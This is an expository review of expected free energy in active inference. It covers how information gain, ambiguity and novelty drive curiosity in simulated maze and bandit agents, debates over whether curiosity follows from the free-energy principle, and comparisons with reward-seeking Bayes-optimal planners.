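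Low ambiguity is not enough to make an observation informative. By the definition above, the dark room that may hide a predator has no ambiguity, because the animal is certain to see black whether or not a predator is there. Information gain equals the uncertainty of the forecast, H[ q(o | π) ], minus the ambiguity. Both are zero here, so the information gain is zero too. An informative observation has to be hard to predict now but easy to predict once the state is known.

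Champion and colleagues examine when the two versions of G agree. Bayes' rule holds only within a single probability distribution, but papers on active inference often apply it across two, mixing terms from the world model with terms from the agent's approximate beliefs. To avoid this, they build one "forecast" distribution out of both. If the forecast obeys Bayes' rule, and if a policy affects observations only through the states it leads to, the two versions are exactly equal.

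A third version, also common, measures risk over states instead of observations. It is never lower than the other two, and it can rank policies differently. For example, two rooms may both be dark, with one much more likely to contain a predator. An agent with preferences about states will avoid the dangerous room, but an agent with preferences only about what it sees has no reason to favour either, because both look black.

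Linking this third version to the others requires the further assumption that states produce observations in the same way in the agent's preferred world as in the real one. Champion and colleagues show that this limits which preferences the agent can have. Their example has two states and two observations, and each state produces its matching observation only 60% of the time. The agent will therefore see the first observation between 40% and 60% of the time, whatever the mix of states. A preference for seeing it 80% of the time would require probabilities of 2 and −1 for the two states, which is impossible. A modeller must either choose preferences that fit the likelihood or give up the link between the versions. This hardly matters for most simulations, since they use one version throughout, but it means the different interpretations of G in the literature are not interchangeable.

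### When the benefit comes later

In 2015 Friston and others demonstrated expected free energy with a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze. *Generalised free energy and active inference* reuses the task and describes its layout. The reward is in either the left or the right arm, and the animal finds the arm without it aversive. A third arm contains a cue that shows which side the reward is on. The starting point and the cue are neutral, so the animal's only reason to visit the cue is to learn where the reward is.

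In van Oostrum and colleagues' version of this task, the animal has two moves and must stay in the left or right arm once it enters. The correct arm gives a reward 98% of the time and a loss otherwise, and the wrong arm does the reverse. A reward is worth 1 nat more than a neutral outcome and a loss 1 nat less.

If only the first move is scored, the cue does slightly better than entering an arm. The cue's information gain is 0.693 nats and its pragmatic value is zero, so G is −0.693. Entering an arm is also informative, because a reward or a loss there almost reveals which side is which. The information gain is 0.595 nats. Reward and loss are equally likely, so the pragmatic value is again zero, and G is −0.595.

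Over two moves, the cue's advantage grows from about 0.1 nats to about 1. An animal that reads the cue and then goes where it points can expect a further 0.96 nats of pragmatic value, for a total G of −1.653. An animal that goes straight into an arm must stay there, whether or not it chose correctly. It learns only a little more from its second outcome, and its total G is −0.662.

That calculation treats the policy as a rule that reacts to the cue. The standard models instead score fixed plans, such as "cue, then left". A fixed plan ends in the wrong arm half the time, so visiting the cue adds only information gain to the plan's score, not expected reward. The animal still benefits from the cue because it plans again after each observation. In van Oostrum and colleagues' example, once the cue has pointed right, the animal enters the right arm with probability 0.52 and the left with probability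 0.08. The rest of the time it goes to the centre or stays at the cue. Champion and colleagues mention a later version, sophisticated inference, which does score reactions, by searching a tree of actions and outcomes. Information gain matters less to such a planner because its search already counts the reward that the information leads to.

Scoring each step separately and adding the results can also count the same information twice. In the same example, the most probable plan at the outset is to visit the cue twice (probability 0.091), ahead of visiting it and then entering a given arm (0.083). The second visit would teach the animal nothing, but the calculation assigns each visit the full 0.693 nats, as if the other had not happened. Replanning corrects the mistake after the first visit, but the approximation still makes the agent look more curious than the exact formula would.

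In a simulation in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, the animal runs the maze many times with the reward always on the same side, and it eventually stops visiting the cue. An agent that didn't represent its own uncertainty about the maze would never visit the cue. It would go straight to one of the arms and, at least in the early trials, miss the reward half the time.

### States and parameters

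So far the animal has known how its world works and has been unsure only about its present state, but it may also be unsure about its model of the world. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, illustrate the difference with tea. Whether there is milk in my tea is a hidden state, which I can learn by looking. The taste of milky tea is a parameter of my world model, and I have to drink some to learn it.

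The agent can treat parameters just as it treats hidden states, as unknowns about which it has beliefs. G then acquires a further term, novelty, the expected information gain about parameters:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

In most simulations, the agent learns parameters by counting how often each state has occurred with each outcome. It estimates an outcome's probability in a given state from that outcome's share of the counts, and a larger total makes it more confident. If a slot machine has paid out once and failed once, the agent puts the chance of a win at 50%, and one more play has a novelty of 0.193 nats. With counts of 10 and 10, the estimate is still 50%, but the novelty is 0.024 nats, and with 100 and 100 it is about 0.0025. The novelty falls because the agent has less left to learn about the machine, even though the next outcome is equally unpredictable in all three cases, with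 a surprisal of 0.693 nats for either a win or a loss.

In the first of the 2019 simulations, a rat chooses 32 times between a safe arm, which always contains a small reward, and a risky arm, which contains either a large reward or nothing. The rat's log preferences are 2 for the small reward, 4 for the large one and −2 for nothing, so the risky arm is the better choice only if it contains the large reward more than two thirds of the time. The rat doesn't know how often it does.

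The rat tries the risky arm repeatedly at the start. When the true rate is 50%, it learns this by about the tenth trial and switches to the safe arm. When the rate is 75%, it mostly stays with the risky arm. Schwartenbeck and colleagues then removed the novelty term. A rat that chose with little randomness never discovered that the 75% arm was better, because its initial estimate of 50% made the arm look worse than the safe one and it had no other reason to go there. A rat that chose more randomly eventually found out by happening to enter the arm often enough, but it developed only a weak preference for it.

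In another version of the task, the risky arm gives its reward 75% of the time in one context and 25% in the other, and a cue reveals which context applies. If the context changes at random from trial to trial, the rat visits the cue nearly every time and enters the risky arm only when the cue is favourable. If the context stays the same, the rat stops checking the cue after about a third of the trials. Without the term for information about hidden states, it ignores the cue and always chooses the safe arm.

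Schwartenbeck and colleagues also compared three rats: one that values only information about parameters, one that values only information about states, and one that explores at random. When there is no cue and the risky arm is good, the parameter explorer collects the most food, while the state explorer never leaves the safe arm. Schwartenbeck and colleagues attribute this to the state explorer's aversion to ambiguous outcomes, though its preferences alone would keep it there. When there is a cue and the context keeps changing, the state explorer does best, because nothing the parameter explorer learns on one trial helps on the next. If the context is stable, both do well and clearly beat the random explorer.

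As expected, each specialist wins the task built around the kind of information it values. The simulations are more useful for showing that the two kinds of curiosity produce different behaviour over time, which an experimenter could look for. Curiosity about parameters should fade with practice, while curiosity about states should persist as long as the states keep changing.

Because G is a sum, it also predicts that information is worth the same whether the stakes are high or low. Schwartenbeck and colleagues report that monkeys don't behave this way. In an experiment by Tommy Blanchard and others, monkeys could choose a gamble that came with advance notice of the result, and they wanted the notice more when more water was at stake. The model matched this behaviour only when the modellers let precision rise with the size of the reward, which made the simulated animal choose more consistently.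 That assumption may be right, since large rewards do attract attention, but it doesn't follow from the formula for G.

### Discovering a rule

Counting outcomes case by case is a slow way to learn something governed by a simple rule. In *Active inference, curiosity and insight* (2017), Friston and others included parameters in expected free energy and added a step where the agent looks for a simpler model. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues return to the task in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) and describe how it works.

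The agent faces three coloured balls, can look at only one at a time, and has to name the correct colour. If the centre ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the ball on the left, and if it is blue, the colour of the ball on the right. An agent that doesn't see the rule has to learn 108 cases separately, because there are 27 arrangements of the balls and four possible responses (three colours or no answer).

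An agent that already knows the rule looks at the centre ball first, because that ball's colour determines where it should look next. In one simulated trial the centre ball is red, so the agent looks left, sees red and answers "red". While it keeps giving the correct answer, it also looks at the ball on the right. That ball has no bearing on the task, so this is about as close as these models come to idle curiosity. The agent looks because it is still uncertain about the ball's colour and there is no penalty for looking.

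An agent that doesn't know the rule uses novelty to choose which cases to try. In the 2017 scheme, it then pauses and tests whether a simpler model, with many of the possible connections between balls and answers removed, would explain its results as well as the full one. This method, Bayesian model reduction, needs no new observations because the agent can compare the models using the counts it already has. Friston and others likened this process to sleep or introspection, and the sudden switch to a simpler model to an "aha moment". *Unveiling the Aha! moment* explains that psychologists usually divide such moments into a pleasurable feeling of sudden certainty and a restructuring of the problem. Model reduction is a reasonable candidate for the restructuring, but it doesn't explain the feeling.

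In the 2017 scheme, the agent collects evidence without considering which rules are still plausible. The 2025 paper adds a third kind of information gain, about the models themselves, so the agent prefers observations that would distinguish between rival rules. The agent adopts a rule once the log odds in its favour pass a threshold. With a threshold of 16 nats, the rule must be nearly nine million times as probable as all the others combined.

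The modellers give the agent a lot of help with this. It knows from the start how the balls, its gaze and its answers work, and has to learn only how these relate to being correct. The modellers also supply the constraints that generate the candidate rules. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem of finding a rule without prior information. An agent can use expected information gain to choose which of its hypotheses to test next, but it has to get the hypotheses from somewhere else.

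## Does curiosity follow from the free-energy principle or is it added?

If an agent scores its policies by expected free energy (G), curiosity follows, because information gain is one of the two parts of G. The dispute is over whether the free-energy principle requires agents to score policies this way. Supporters often present G as the form variational free energy takes when an agent looks ahead. If they are right, any system that obeys the principle and plans ahead has to value information. Otherwise, active inference adds curiosity to the principle, much as an engineer adds an exploration bonus to a reward.

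### The argument from self-consistency

The usual argument for G is a reductio ad absurdum, which Millidge and colleagues trace to papers by Friston and others from 2015 and 2019. An agent's prior beliefs about which policies it will pursue influence what it does. According to the free-energy principle, everything about the agent that changes, including whatever determines its policies, changes to minimise free energy. If the agent did not expect to minimise free energy in future, it would choose policies that fail to minimise it, and so would not be a free-energy minimiser. The only consistent prior is therefore that it will choose policies with low future free energy. Since the future is uncertain, this has to be an expected value.

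Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes an agent that begins with a prior making each policy's probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the policy's expected free energy. The agent then adjusts these probabilities for the variational free energy that each policy incurs. The adjustment is ordinary free-energy minimisation, and the value placed on information comes entirely from the prior. Friston and colleagues similarly describe planning as emerging "by placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy".

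But an agent could have a different prior. Suppose an animal expects to do whatever it did yesterday. Without ever going to look, it can still infer the cause of each sound as well as its world model allows. This keeps its variational free energy as low as a change of belief can make it. A supporter can reply that this animal will do worse over time, but showing that requires a measure of the free energy a policy will lead to, and the reductio relies on the assumption that this measure is G.

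### The free energy of the future

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley looked for the measure that changes variational free energy as little as possible. Variational free energy compares an agent's beliefs after an observation with its world model. For an observation that has not happened yet, they kept the same terms, made them depend on the policy, and averaged over the observations the agent predicts. They named the result the free energy of the future, or FEF:

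FEF(π) = Σ q(o, s | π) ln [ q(s | o, π) / p̃(o, s) ]

Here p̃(o, s) is a world model with the agent's goals built in. It also appears in G, where it was written as the product of the preference prior C(o) and the beliefs q(s | o, π). The two formulas differ only in the numerator:

G(π) = Σ q(o, s | π) ln [ q(s | π) / p̃(o, s) ]

FEF uses the agent's beliefs after the observation, and G uses its beliefs before it. The effect of this small change becomes clear when one splits FEF into complexity and accuracy, as with ordinary free energy:

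FEF(π) = Σ q(o | π) D( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) − Σ q(o, s | π) ln p̃(o | s)

The first sum is complexity, or how far the agent expects its beliefs to move, and it exactly equals the expected information gain. G subtracts this quantity, so a policy scores better when the agent expects to learn more from it. FEF adds it, which makes the score worse, as complexity normally does in variational free energy. When the animal heard the rustle in the grass, the 0.134 nats by which its beliefs moved counted as a penalty.

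Subtracting one formula from the other gives

G(π) = FEF(π) − information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that information gain is in the expected free energy (G) "by construction", and that an agent minimising free energy into the future need not explore. They note that Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković proposed an equivalent of the free energy of the future (FEF) in 2018 and called it "predicted free energy".

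"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" describes an agent that minimises the free energy of the future (FEF) as pursuing its goals while exploring as little as possible. This is slightly too strong, because accuracy also changes from one policy to another. Suppose an animal looking for food can consult a perfect cue, a 90% cue or a noise screen, and leave out its preferences, so that p̃ is just its ordinary world model. The perfect cue has a complexity of 0.693 nats and no loss of accuracy, since the animal could predict the reading exactly if it knew where the food was. The noise screen has no complexity but a 0.693-nat loss of accuracy, and the 90% cue has a complexity of 0.368 nats and a 0.325-nat loss of accuracy. All three devices therefore have an FEF of 0.693 nats, which is the entropy of the animal's forecast, while not looking has an FEF of 0. The animal avoids all three equally because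 it can't predict what any of them will show, which is the behaviour critics expected when they raised the dark-room problem.

### A bound in the wrong direction

Variational free energy matters to the principle because it is an upper bound on surprisal. Millidge and colleagues require any version for the future to be an upper bound on expected surprisal, which is the average of −ln C(o) over the observations the agent predicts. Expected surprisal is low when the agent expects to get what it prefers. FEF meets the requirement because it equals expected surprisal if the agent's beliefs match the exact posterior and is higher if they don't.

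With exact beliefs, G equals expected surprisal minus information gain. Information gain is never negative, so G is a lower bound on expected surprisal, and lowering G does not guarantee that expected surprisal will fall. An option with higher expected surprisal has the lower G whenever its extra information gain exceeds the difference in surprisal. In the cue example, consulting the perfect cue has an expected surprisal 0.3 nats higher than not looking, but its G is 0.393 nats lower.

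When the agent's beliefs are approximate, the approximation error adds to G. If this error is larger than the information gain, G is an upper bound after all. Millidge and colleagues expect this mainly in the early stages of inference, when the agent's beliefs are still poor, because good inference reduces the error while the agent seeks out information.

One possible reply is that G approaches expected surprisal as the agent learns, because there is less information left to gain, and that what the agent has learned may help it get what it prefers. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument. They point out that it is also the standard justification for exploration bonuses that engineers add by hand, which is that exploring gives up some reward now to gain more later.

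They also examine attempts to derive G directly from expected surprisal. One works only if hidden states and observations are independent, in which case observations reveal nothing about hidden states. Another, from Thomas Parr's 2019 thesis, assumes that the agent's beliefs are the same before and after the observation. Information gain is the divergence between those two sets of beliefs, so the assumption makes it zero.

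### Predicted and desired futures

Millidge and colleagues wanted to keep exploration but give it a clearer basis. They propose a replacement for G, the free energy of the expected future, or FEEF:

FEEF(π) = Σ q(o, s | π) ln [ q(o, s | π) / p̃(o, s) ]

The free energy of the expected future (FEEF) is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants. The agent keeps an unbiased model for forecasting and a second one, biased towards its goals, for comparison. Information gain appears in FEEF with the same sign as in the expected free energy, G. Unlike G, FEEF turns into variational free energy once the agent has made the observation, so the agent can use a single objective for perceiving and planning. Millidge and colleagues suggest one could therefore argue that the free-energy principle requires FEEF, though they leave open which objective it requires, if any.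 *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) applies FEEF to agents that are also learning their world model, and separates the information they gain about states from the information about parameters.

According to Millidge and colleagues, agents that minimise FEEF will explore just as agents that minimise G do. The two objectives have the same information-gain term, but the agents may still make different choices, because FEEF equals G minus ambiguity and so noisier observations improve the FEEF score. The table gives the values of all three objectives for the cue example, in nats relative to not looking. These values assume that the animal's beliefs are exact and that its desired future combines the preference prior with its posterior beliefs.

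| Option | Information gain | FEF | G | FEEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cue | 0.693 | 0.3 | −0.393 | −0.393 |
| 90% cue | 0.368 | 0.3 | −0.068 | −0.393 |
| Noise screen | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.393 |
| Not looking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An animal that minimises the free energy of the future (FEF) does not look at any of the three devices. One that minimises expected free energy (G) prefers the perfect cue. One that minimises the free energy of the expected future (FEEF) wants to look at a device but likes the noise screen as much as the perfect cue, because under these assumptions FEEF reduces to risk, which is the same for all three. The choice of objective therefore determines both whether the animal is curious and whether it can tell information from noise.

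In the same year, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley joined Anil Seth in replying to Sun and Firestone about the dark room. In their letter, they cited the paper that introduced FEF and wrote that epistemic terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism, instead of being bolted on". The letter and that paper are compatible if "naturally" means only that information gain appears once one has chosen G or FEEF. But they also wrote that an agent compelled to minimise long-term prediction error must reduce its uncertainty about the world, and FEF is a counterexample. They added that epistemic terms arise only in inference over extended sequences, whereas G contains information gain even for a single future step.

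### Curiosity from a steady state

Millidge and colleagues limit their argument to agents that act in discrete steps, and they accept that the missing derivation might come from the physics of continuous time. Friston, Da Costa and others have looked for it there.

The argument starts with a physical system whose motion has a predictable part and a random part. If the system persists, it keeps returning to a characteristic range of states after disturbances, as a healthy person's temperature returns to about 37°C. In the long run, each state has a stable probability, and this set of probabilities is the system's steady state. The states the system visits most often have the lowest surprisal, so they can be treated as the states it prefers. Courses of action also have probabilities, and physicists call the most probable one the path of least action. Da Costa explains that an organism described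 coarsely enough obeys classical mechanics, even though its environment may not, and that its most likely path then minimises expected free energy.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* therefore uses G to score these paths and divides it into expected cost and expected information gain. In Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), the information gain is how much the senses reveal about the outside world, given the system's internal states and actions.

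If the derivation is sound, nobody has to decide what the "free energy of the future" should be, because G follows from the statistics of systems that persist. Millidge and colleagues respond in a footnote that this argument recasts everything in terms of a different quantity, a Gibbs free energy, and leaves open why a system should minimise that.

A bigger limitation for a theory of curiosity is that the derivation describes what a system will probably do, given its steady state. A limpet that seldom leaves its patch of rock also persists, so its most likely paths should minimise G too. Its G includes information gain, but the disadvantages of moving may always outweigh it. To predict whether an animal will explore, we have to know its steady state, which we learn mainly by watching what the animal does. The derivation therefore doesn't imply that any such system will seek information, even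 though G includes information gain for all of them.

### Epistemic priors

A more recent reply keeps variational free energy as the objective and changes the model instead. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) were dissatisfied with existing planners, which usually search a tree of possible actions or work through a list of policies using hand-designed procedures. Such procedures fit poorly with the claim that all cognition comes from minimising variational free energy. De Vries and colleagues proved that an agent could plan with G by minimising variational free energy alone if its world model included extra factors, which they call epistemic priors. They had not yet run any simulations.

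In a paper with the same title, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) revised the priors and tested them. The table gives their three priors up to a constant factor, where θ stands for the parameters of the world model.

| Prior over | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | exp( H[ q(s \| π) ] ) | Plans that leave many future states open |
| States | exp( −average H[ q(o \| s, θ) ] ) | States with predictable observations |
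| Observations and states | exp( D( q(θ \| o, s) ‖ q(θ \| s) ) ) | Observations that teach the agent about its parameters |

These work because variational free energy contains the negative logarithm of the model. Multiplying the model by exp(X) therefore subtracts the average of X from free energy. The prior over plans subtracts the entropy of the future states, which together with the agent's preferences about states makes up risk. The prior over states adds ambiguity, and the remaining one subtracts novelty. Risk plus ambiguity minus novelty is G, so the total is

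F = average G + complexity + constant

Complexity here is the divergence between the agent's beliefs about the future and its world model without the extra factors. An agent that minimises F favours plans with low G, though complexity and any prior habits also affect its choice.

This is a real result about planning, because it shows that an agent can perceive and plan by minimising the same kind of quantity. It is much weaker as a derivation of curiosity, because Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors so that the derivation would produce G. The same method would work for almost any motive. For example, if we multiplied the model by exp(number of red objects seen), an agent that hunts for red objects would also be minimising variational free energy. The theorem therefore shows that the principle allows curiosity, but not that it requires it.

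Epistemic priors also differ from ordinary priors because they depend on q, the beliefs the agent is trying to compute. The animal in the grass gave a predator a prior probability of 0.2, and that number stayed the same while it worked out what the rustle meant. An epistemic prior changes whenever the beliefs do, so the agent has to find beliefs that are optimal under the priors those same beliefs generate. Nuijten and colleagues report that standard optimisation methods converged reliably in all their tests. There is still a conceptual problem, because free energy is a bound on surprisal under a given model, and here the model changes along with the beliefs. In defence of epistemic priors, information gain is by definition about how observations would change beliefs, so a prior that encodes it has to refer to those beliefs.

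Later papers clarify what this approach adds. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, rewrote the original 2025 objective as ordinary free energy plus a few entropy terms, and found that a single prior could replace two of the original three priors. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, proved that epistemic priors alone are not enough for proper planning with G. The agent also needs a "planning correction" that turns inference about its actions into a search for the best policy. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) explains that the correction cancels a term in variational free energy that rewards varied actions.

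The planning correction changes the objective itself. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) describes the result as variational free energy plus two corrections, one for the entropy of the policy and one for expected free energy. Changing the objective loses some of the appeal of the original idea, which was to change only the model, and makes the value of information look more like an addition.

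### Agents with and without the priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries compared three objectives, all forms of variational free energy. The plain objective uses only the world model and the agent's preferences. Agents that plan with it are prone to wishful thinking, because they infer what they would do if they reached their goal and so tend to assume that chance events will go their way. The planning objective includes a correction for this from a 2024 paper by Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and others. Only the epistemic objective includes epistemic priors. Where possible, they also ran two established planners that use G: the standard one, which scores fixed plans, and sophisticated inference, which also scores how the agent would react to new observations.

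The easiest test reused the T-shaped maze but let the agent move only between neighbouring locations, so it had to plan several steps ahead to use the cue. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors visited the cue every time and always found the reward. The agents with the plain and planning objectives never visited the cue and succeeded in 48% and 52% of episodes. Each always went to the same arm, so its success rate was just how often the reward happened to be there. Both established planners also succeeded in every episode.

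The Reactivity Maze is harder because the agent has to adapt its plan along the way. Five locations form a ring. Two of them could be the goal, and a hidden variable determines which one is. A knob sets how reliably the agent moves. At the top setting every move works, and at lower settings the agent may fall into a safe zone that it cannot leave. Ending at the correct goal with the knob at the top earns 1 point, ending anywhere else on the ring at that setting loses 1, and ending in the safe zone earns 0.33. Visiting a cue reveals the goal but carries a small penalty. The agent then resumes from a random location on the ring, so its next move has to depend on where it lands.

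| Method (200 episodes) | Visited the cue | Reached the correct goal | Ended in the safe zone | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 6% | 0.96 |
| Standard planning with G | 66% | 61% | 21% | 0.56 |
| Planning objective | 0% | 17% | 64% | 0.18 |
| Plain objective | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |

The standard planner missed the cue in a third of episodes even though its score includes information gain. It evaluates fixed plans, so it can't account for its later ability to react to what the cue shows.

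Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, separated information-seeking from the ability to use the information. They ran 100 episodes of the maze with slightly different settings, and the agent with epistemic priors reached the correct goal in 98% of them. They then gave another agent the same priors but prevented its planned actions from depending on future states or on the location of the goal. This agent still visited the cue every time, but it reached the correct goal in only 1% of episodes because it could not plan around what it might learn.

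In the third environment, DoorKey, the agent sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the room beyond. The epistemic priors made no difference to the success rate. Over 100 episodes, the agents with the epistemic and planning objectives both succeeded 89% of the time, against 4% for the plain objective. The agent with the priors was a little slower, averaging 30.7 steps against 27.3. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the key and the door come into view as the agent moves around, so it doesn't have to seek out information. The two established planners could not run in this environment because it has too many possible states and observations.

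The priors worked as designed in these experiments. Nuijten and colleagues call them "necessary and sufficient" for information seeking, but the experiments don't show that they are necessary. The established planners also visited cues, using G directly. None of the tests included an agent that pursues only reward but takes into account what it would learn from the cue and how it would then act. Such an agent might visit the cue just because the information would help it get more reward.

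### Other motives that fit

If the free-energy principle does not dictate G, an agent could have some other built-in motive and still count as an active-inference agent. Martin Biehl and colleagues suggested this in 2018, and Millidge and colleagues agree. One candidate is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. An agent has high empowerment when it can reliably bring about many different outcomes.

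Kiefer compares empowerment and active inference with a third proposal, maximum occupancy, in which agents try to take as many different paths through actions and states as they can. On this view, an animal eats in order to keep moving and acting, and death is bad because it ends all variety. Kiefer argues that all three are forms of constrained entropy maximisation, meaning that each maximises the variety of something within limits. The limit for empowerment is that outcomes must stay under the agent's control, and for active inference it is that beliefs must fit the evidence. Maximum occupancy has no explicit limit, but Kiefer argues that it has an implicit one, because an agent must survive to keep exploring.

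These motives have a similar mathematical form but can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose an animal has mapped a maze completely and can always tell where it is. It has no information left to gain, so under G only its preferences matter, and it might settle next to the food. If it maximised empowerment instead, it would tend to wait at a junction, where it can reach the most places. If it maximised occupancy, it would keep wandering through the maze.

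## Would an agent that only wants reward explore anyway?

An agent that values only reward will often explore, because what it learns can help it get more reward later. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, formalised this in 1966 by defining the value of information as the reward a decision-maker would give up to resolve an uncertainty. If the pursuit of later reward explains most curious behaviour, the information-gain term in expected free energy (G) may be unnecessary.

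### Paying for a cue

Suppose food is equally likely to be in the left or the right arm of a maze. The correct arm gives a reward of +1, the wrong arm gives −1, and looking at a perfectly reliable cue beforehand reduces the reward by 0.1. An animal that chooses without looking gets 0 on average. If it looks first, it always enters the correct arm and gets 0.9. It should therefore look, even if it attaches no value to knowledge itself.

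In general, let R(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s. The value of an observation, before subtracting its cost, is

Σ p(o) max Σ q(s | o) R(s, a) − max Σ q(s) R(s, a)

where each "max" picks the best action. In the first part, the agent picks an action after each possible observation, and in the second it has to pick one action for all of them. The difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it sees.

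By this measure, a cue that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.8, or 0.7 after the cost, and a screen showing random noise is worth nothing. The reward-seeker ranks the three devices in the same order as an agent that minimises G.

The two agents can disagree when information can't change a choice. If the animal is already 95% sure that the food is on the left, even a 90% cue pointing right only lowers its confidence to 68%. It will go left whatever the cue shows, so the cue is worth nothing to a reward-seeker, although the expected information gain is 0.080 nats. The same is true if both arms give the same reward. A reward-seeker then won't give up 0.1 units of reward to see the perfect cue, but an agent that minimises G will if one unit of reward counts as one nat, because the cue still provides 0.693 nats.

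They can also disagree about when to stop exploring. Suppose one lever always pays 0.55, and another has paid 1 once and nothing once, so the animal estimates its average payoff at 0.5. With one pull left, a reward-seeker takes the safe lever. With two left, it tries the uncertain lever first, because it can stay there after a win and switch after a failure. Its expected total is then 1.108, compared with 1.10 for two safe pulls. An agent that minimises G would choose the uncertain lever even on the last pull, because the 0.193 nats of novelty outweigh the 0.05 of lost reward.

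### Planning over future beliefs

To see that looking is worth 0.9, the animal has to work out what it would believe after each reading and what it would then do. Engineers solve such problems by treating the agent's belief as the state. Each action leads to new beliefs with certain probabilities, and the value of a belief is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible. As *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains, this value already includes the benefit of gathering information. An agent that follows the best rule for choosing actions from its beliefs is called "Bayes-optimal".

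A reward-seeking agent that only compares fixed plans will not look at the cue, because "look, then go left" and "look, then go right" are each worth −0.1, which is worse than choosing without looking. Some planners make the opposite mistake and assume that they will know the hidden state at the next step whatever they do. If waiting doesn't reduce its reward, such an agent has no reason to give up reward to see the cue.

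Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, tested reward-seekers that do plan over their beliefs. In the Tiger problem, a standard benchmark, the agent chooses between two options, gaining 10 points for the right one and losing 100 for the wrong one. Before choosing, it can listen for a clue that is right 85% of the time, but it loses 1 point each time it listens. A reward-seeker that planned six steps ahead listened 4.28 times on average and chose correctly in 99.5% of episodes. An agent that minimised G had the same success rate, and adding information gain made no detectable difference.

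This result conflicts with a common way of presenting G. In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (2021), Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues simulated three mice in the T-shaped maze for 50 trials. The mouse that minimised G visited the cue and then collected the cheese every time. The mouse that maximised information gain visited the cue but never went for the cheese. The mouse that maximised expected utility was as likely to wait at the centre as to visit the cue. Sajid and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility produces purely exploitative behaviour.

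But all three mice chose among ten fixed plans. The correct arm was worth 6 and the wrong one −6, so at first every plan had an expected utility of zero. Four of the plans began at the cue and four began by waiting, which explains the reward-only mouse's indifference. When it happened to visit the cue, it used the information to go to the arm with the cheese. If it had planned over its future beliefs, it would have valued a visit to the cue at 5.76, because the correct arm gave the reward 98% of the time, and it would have gone there on every trial. The simulation therefore shows how removing information gain affects a planner that compares fixed plans, but it does not show that wanting only reward makes an agent incurious.

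Nuijten and colleagues' claim that epistemic priors are "necessary" for information seeking needs the same qualification. Without the priors, their agents could only plan actions that depended at most on location, not on what the cue would show. In the Reactivity Maze, a reward-seeker that planned over its beliefs would read the cue anyway, because reading it raises its highest expected score from 0.33 points to 1. Nuijten and de Vries treat the drive to visit a cue and the ability to react to it as separate components, but for a Bayes-optimal agent, the visit is worthwhile because the agent can react to the cue.

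### Information gain as a shortcut

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and the tree of future observations grows quickly. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, argues that G uses information gain to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. In its standard form, G evaluates fixed plans, which leaves out the value of reacting to new observations, and adds information gain to partly make up for it. The approximation could reduce the computation needed, although Wei warns that information gain can itself be hard to calculate.

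The replacement is reasonable because information gain limits how much an observation can be worth. For a single decision, Wei shows that the value is at most

R_max √(2 × information gain)

where R_max is the largest possible reward or loss. In the maze, this gives a limit of 1.18 for the perfect cue, which is worth 1, and 0.86 for the 90% cue, which is worth 0.8. For the animal that is already 95% sure, the limit is 0.40 but the cue is worth nothing. An observation with no information gain is therefore always useless, but an informative one may be useless too.

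Wei's main theorem gives upper limits on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. The limit is lower for agents that minimise G than for agents that compare fixed plans by reward alone, but that doesn't guarantee they have less regret. The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. One is that the G-minimiser's choices are, by a certain measure, at least as close to optimal as the other agent's. Another is that every step provides at least 2 nats of information, enough to distinguish more than seven equally likely possibilities. A cue that distinguishes two arms provides at most 0.693 nats, so the theorem doesn't cover the T-maze. An agent also can't keep gaining 2 nats a step if the hidden state never changes, because it soon has nothing left to learn. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many environments the value of information soon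 falls to zero, which leaves little difference between the policies.

Cooper and Velasquez provide more direct evidence that information gain can make up for limited foresight. In one of their tasks, an agent searches for a target on a grid of 64 squares. Each scan indicates which of two groups of squares contains the target, and is right 80% of the time. Finding the target would take six scans even if they were perfect, but the agents looked only two steps ahead. The agent that sought only reward found the target in 2.5% of episodes, while the agent that also valued information found it in 66.5%. *Active Inference* (2026) illustrates the same point with a T-maze agent that looks only one step ahead but still visits the cue.

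Animals can't search every possible future, so valuing information for its own sake could be a good way for them to get reward. Curiosity would then be useful for much the same reason as a sweet tooth, which leads an animal to energy without the animal having to calculate what the energy is for. This supports including an information term in models of behaviour, but it justifies the term by the reward that curiosity brings, not by the free-energy principle.

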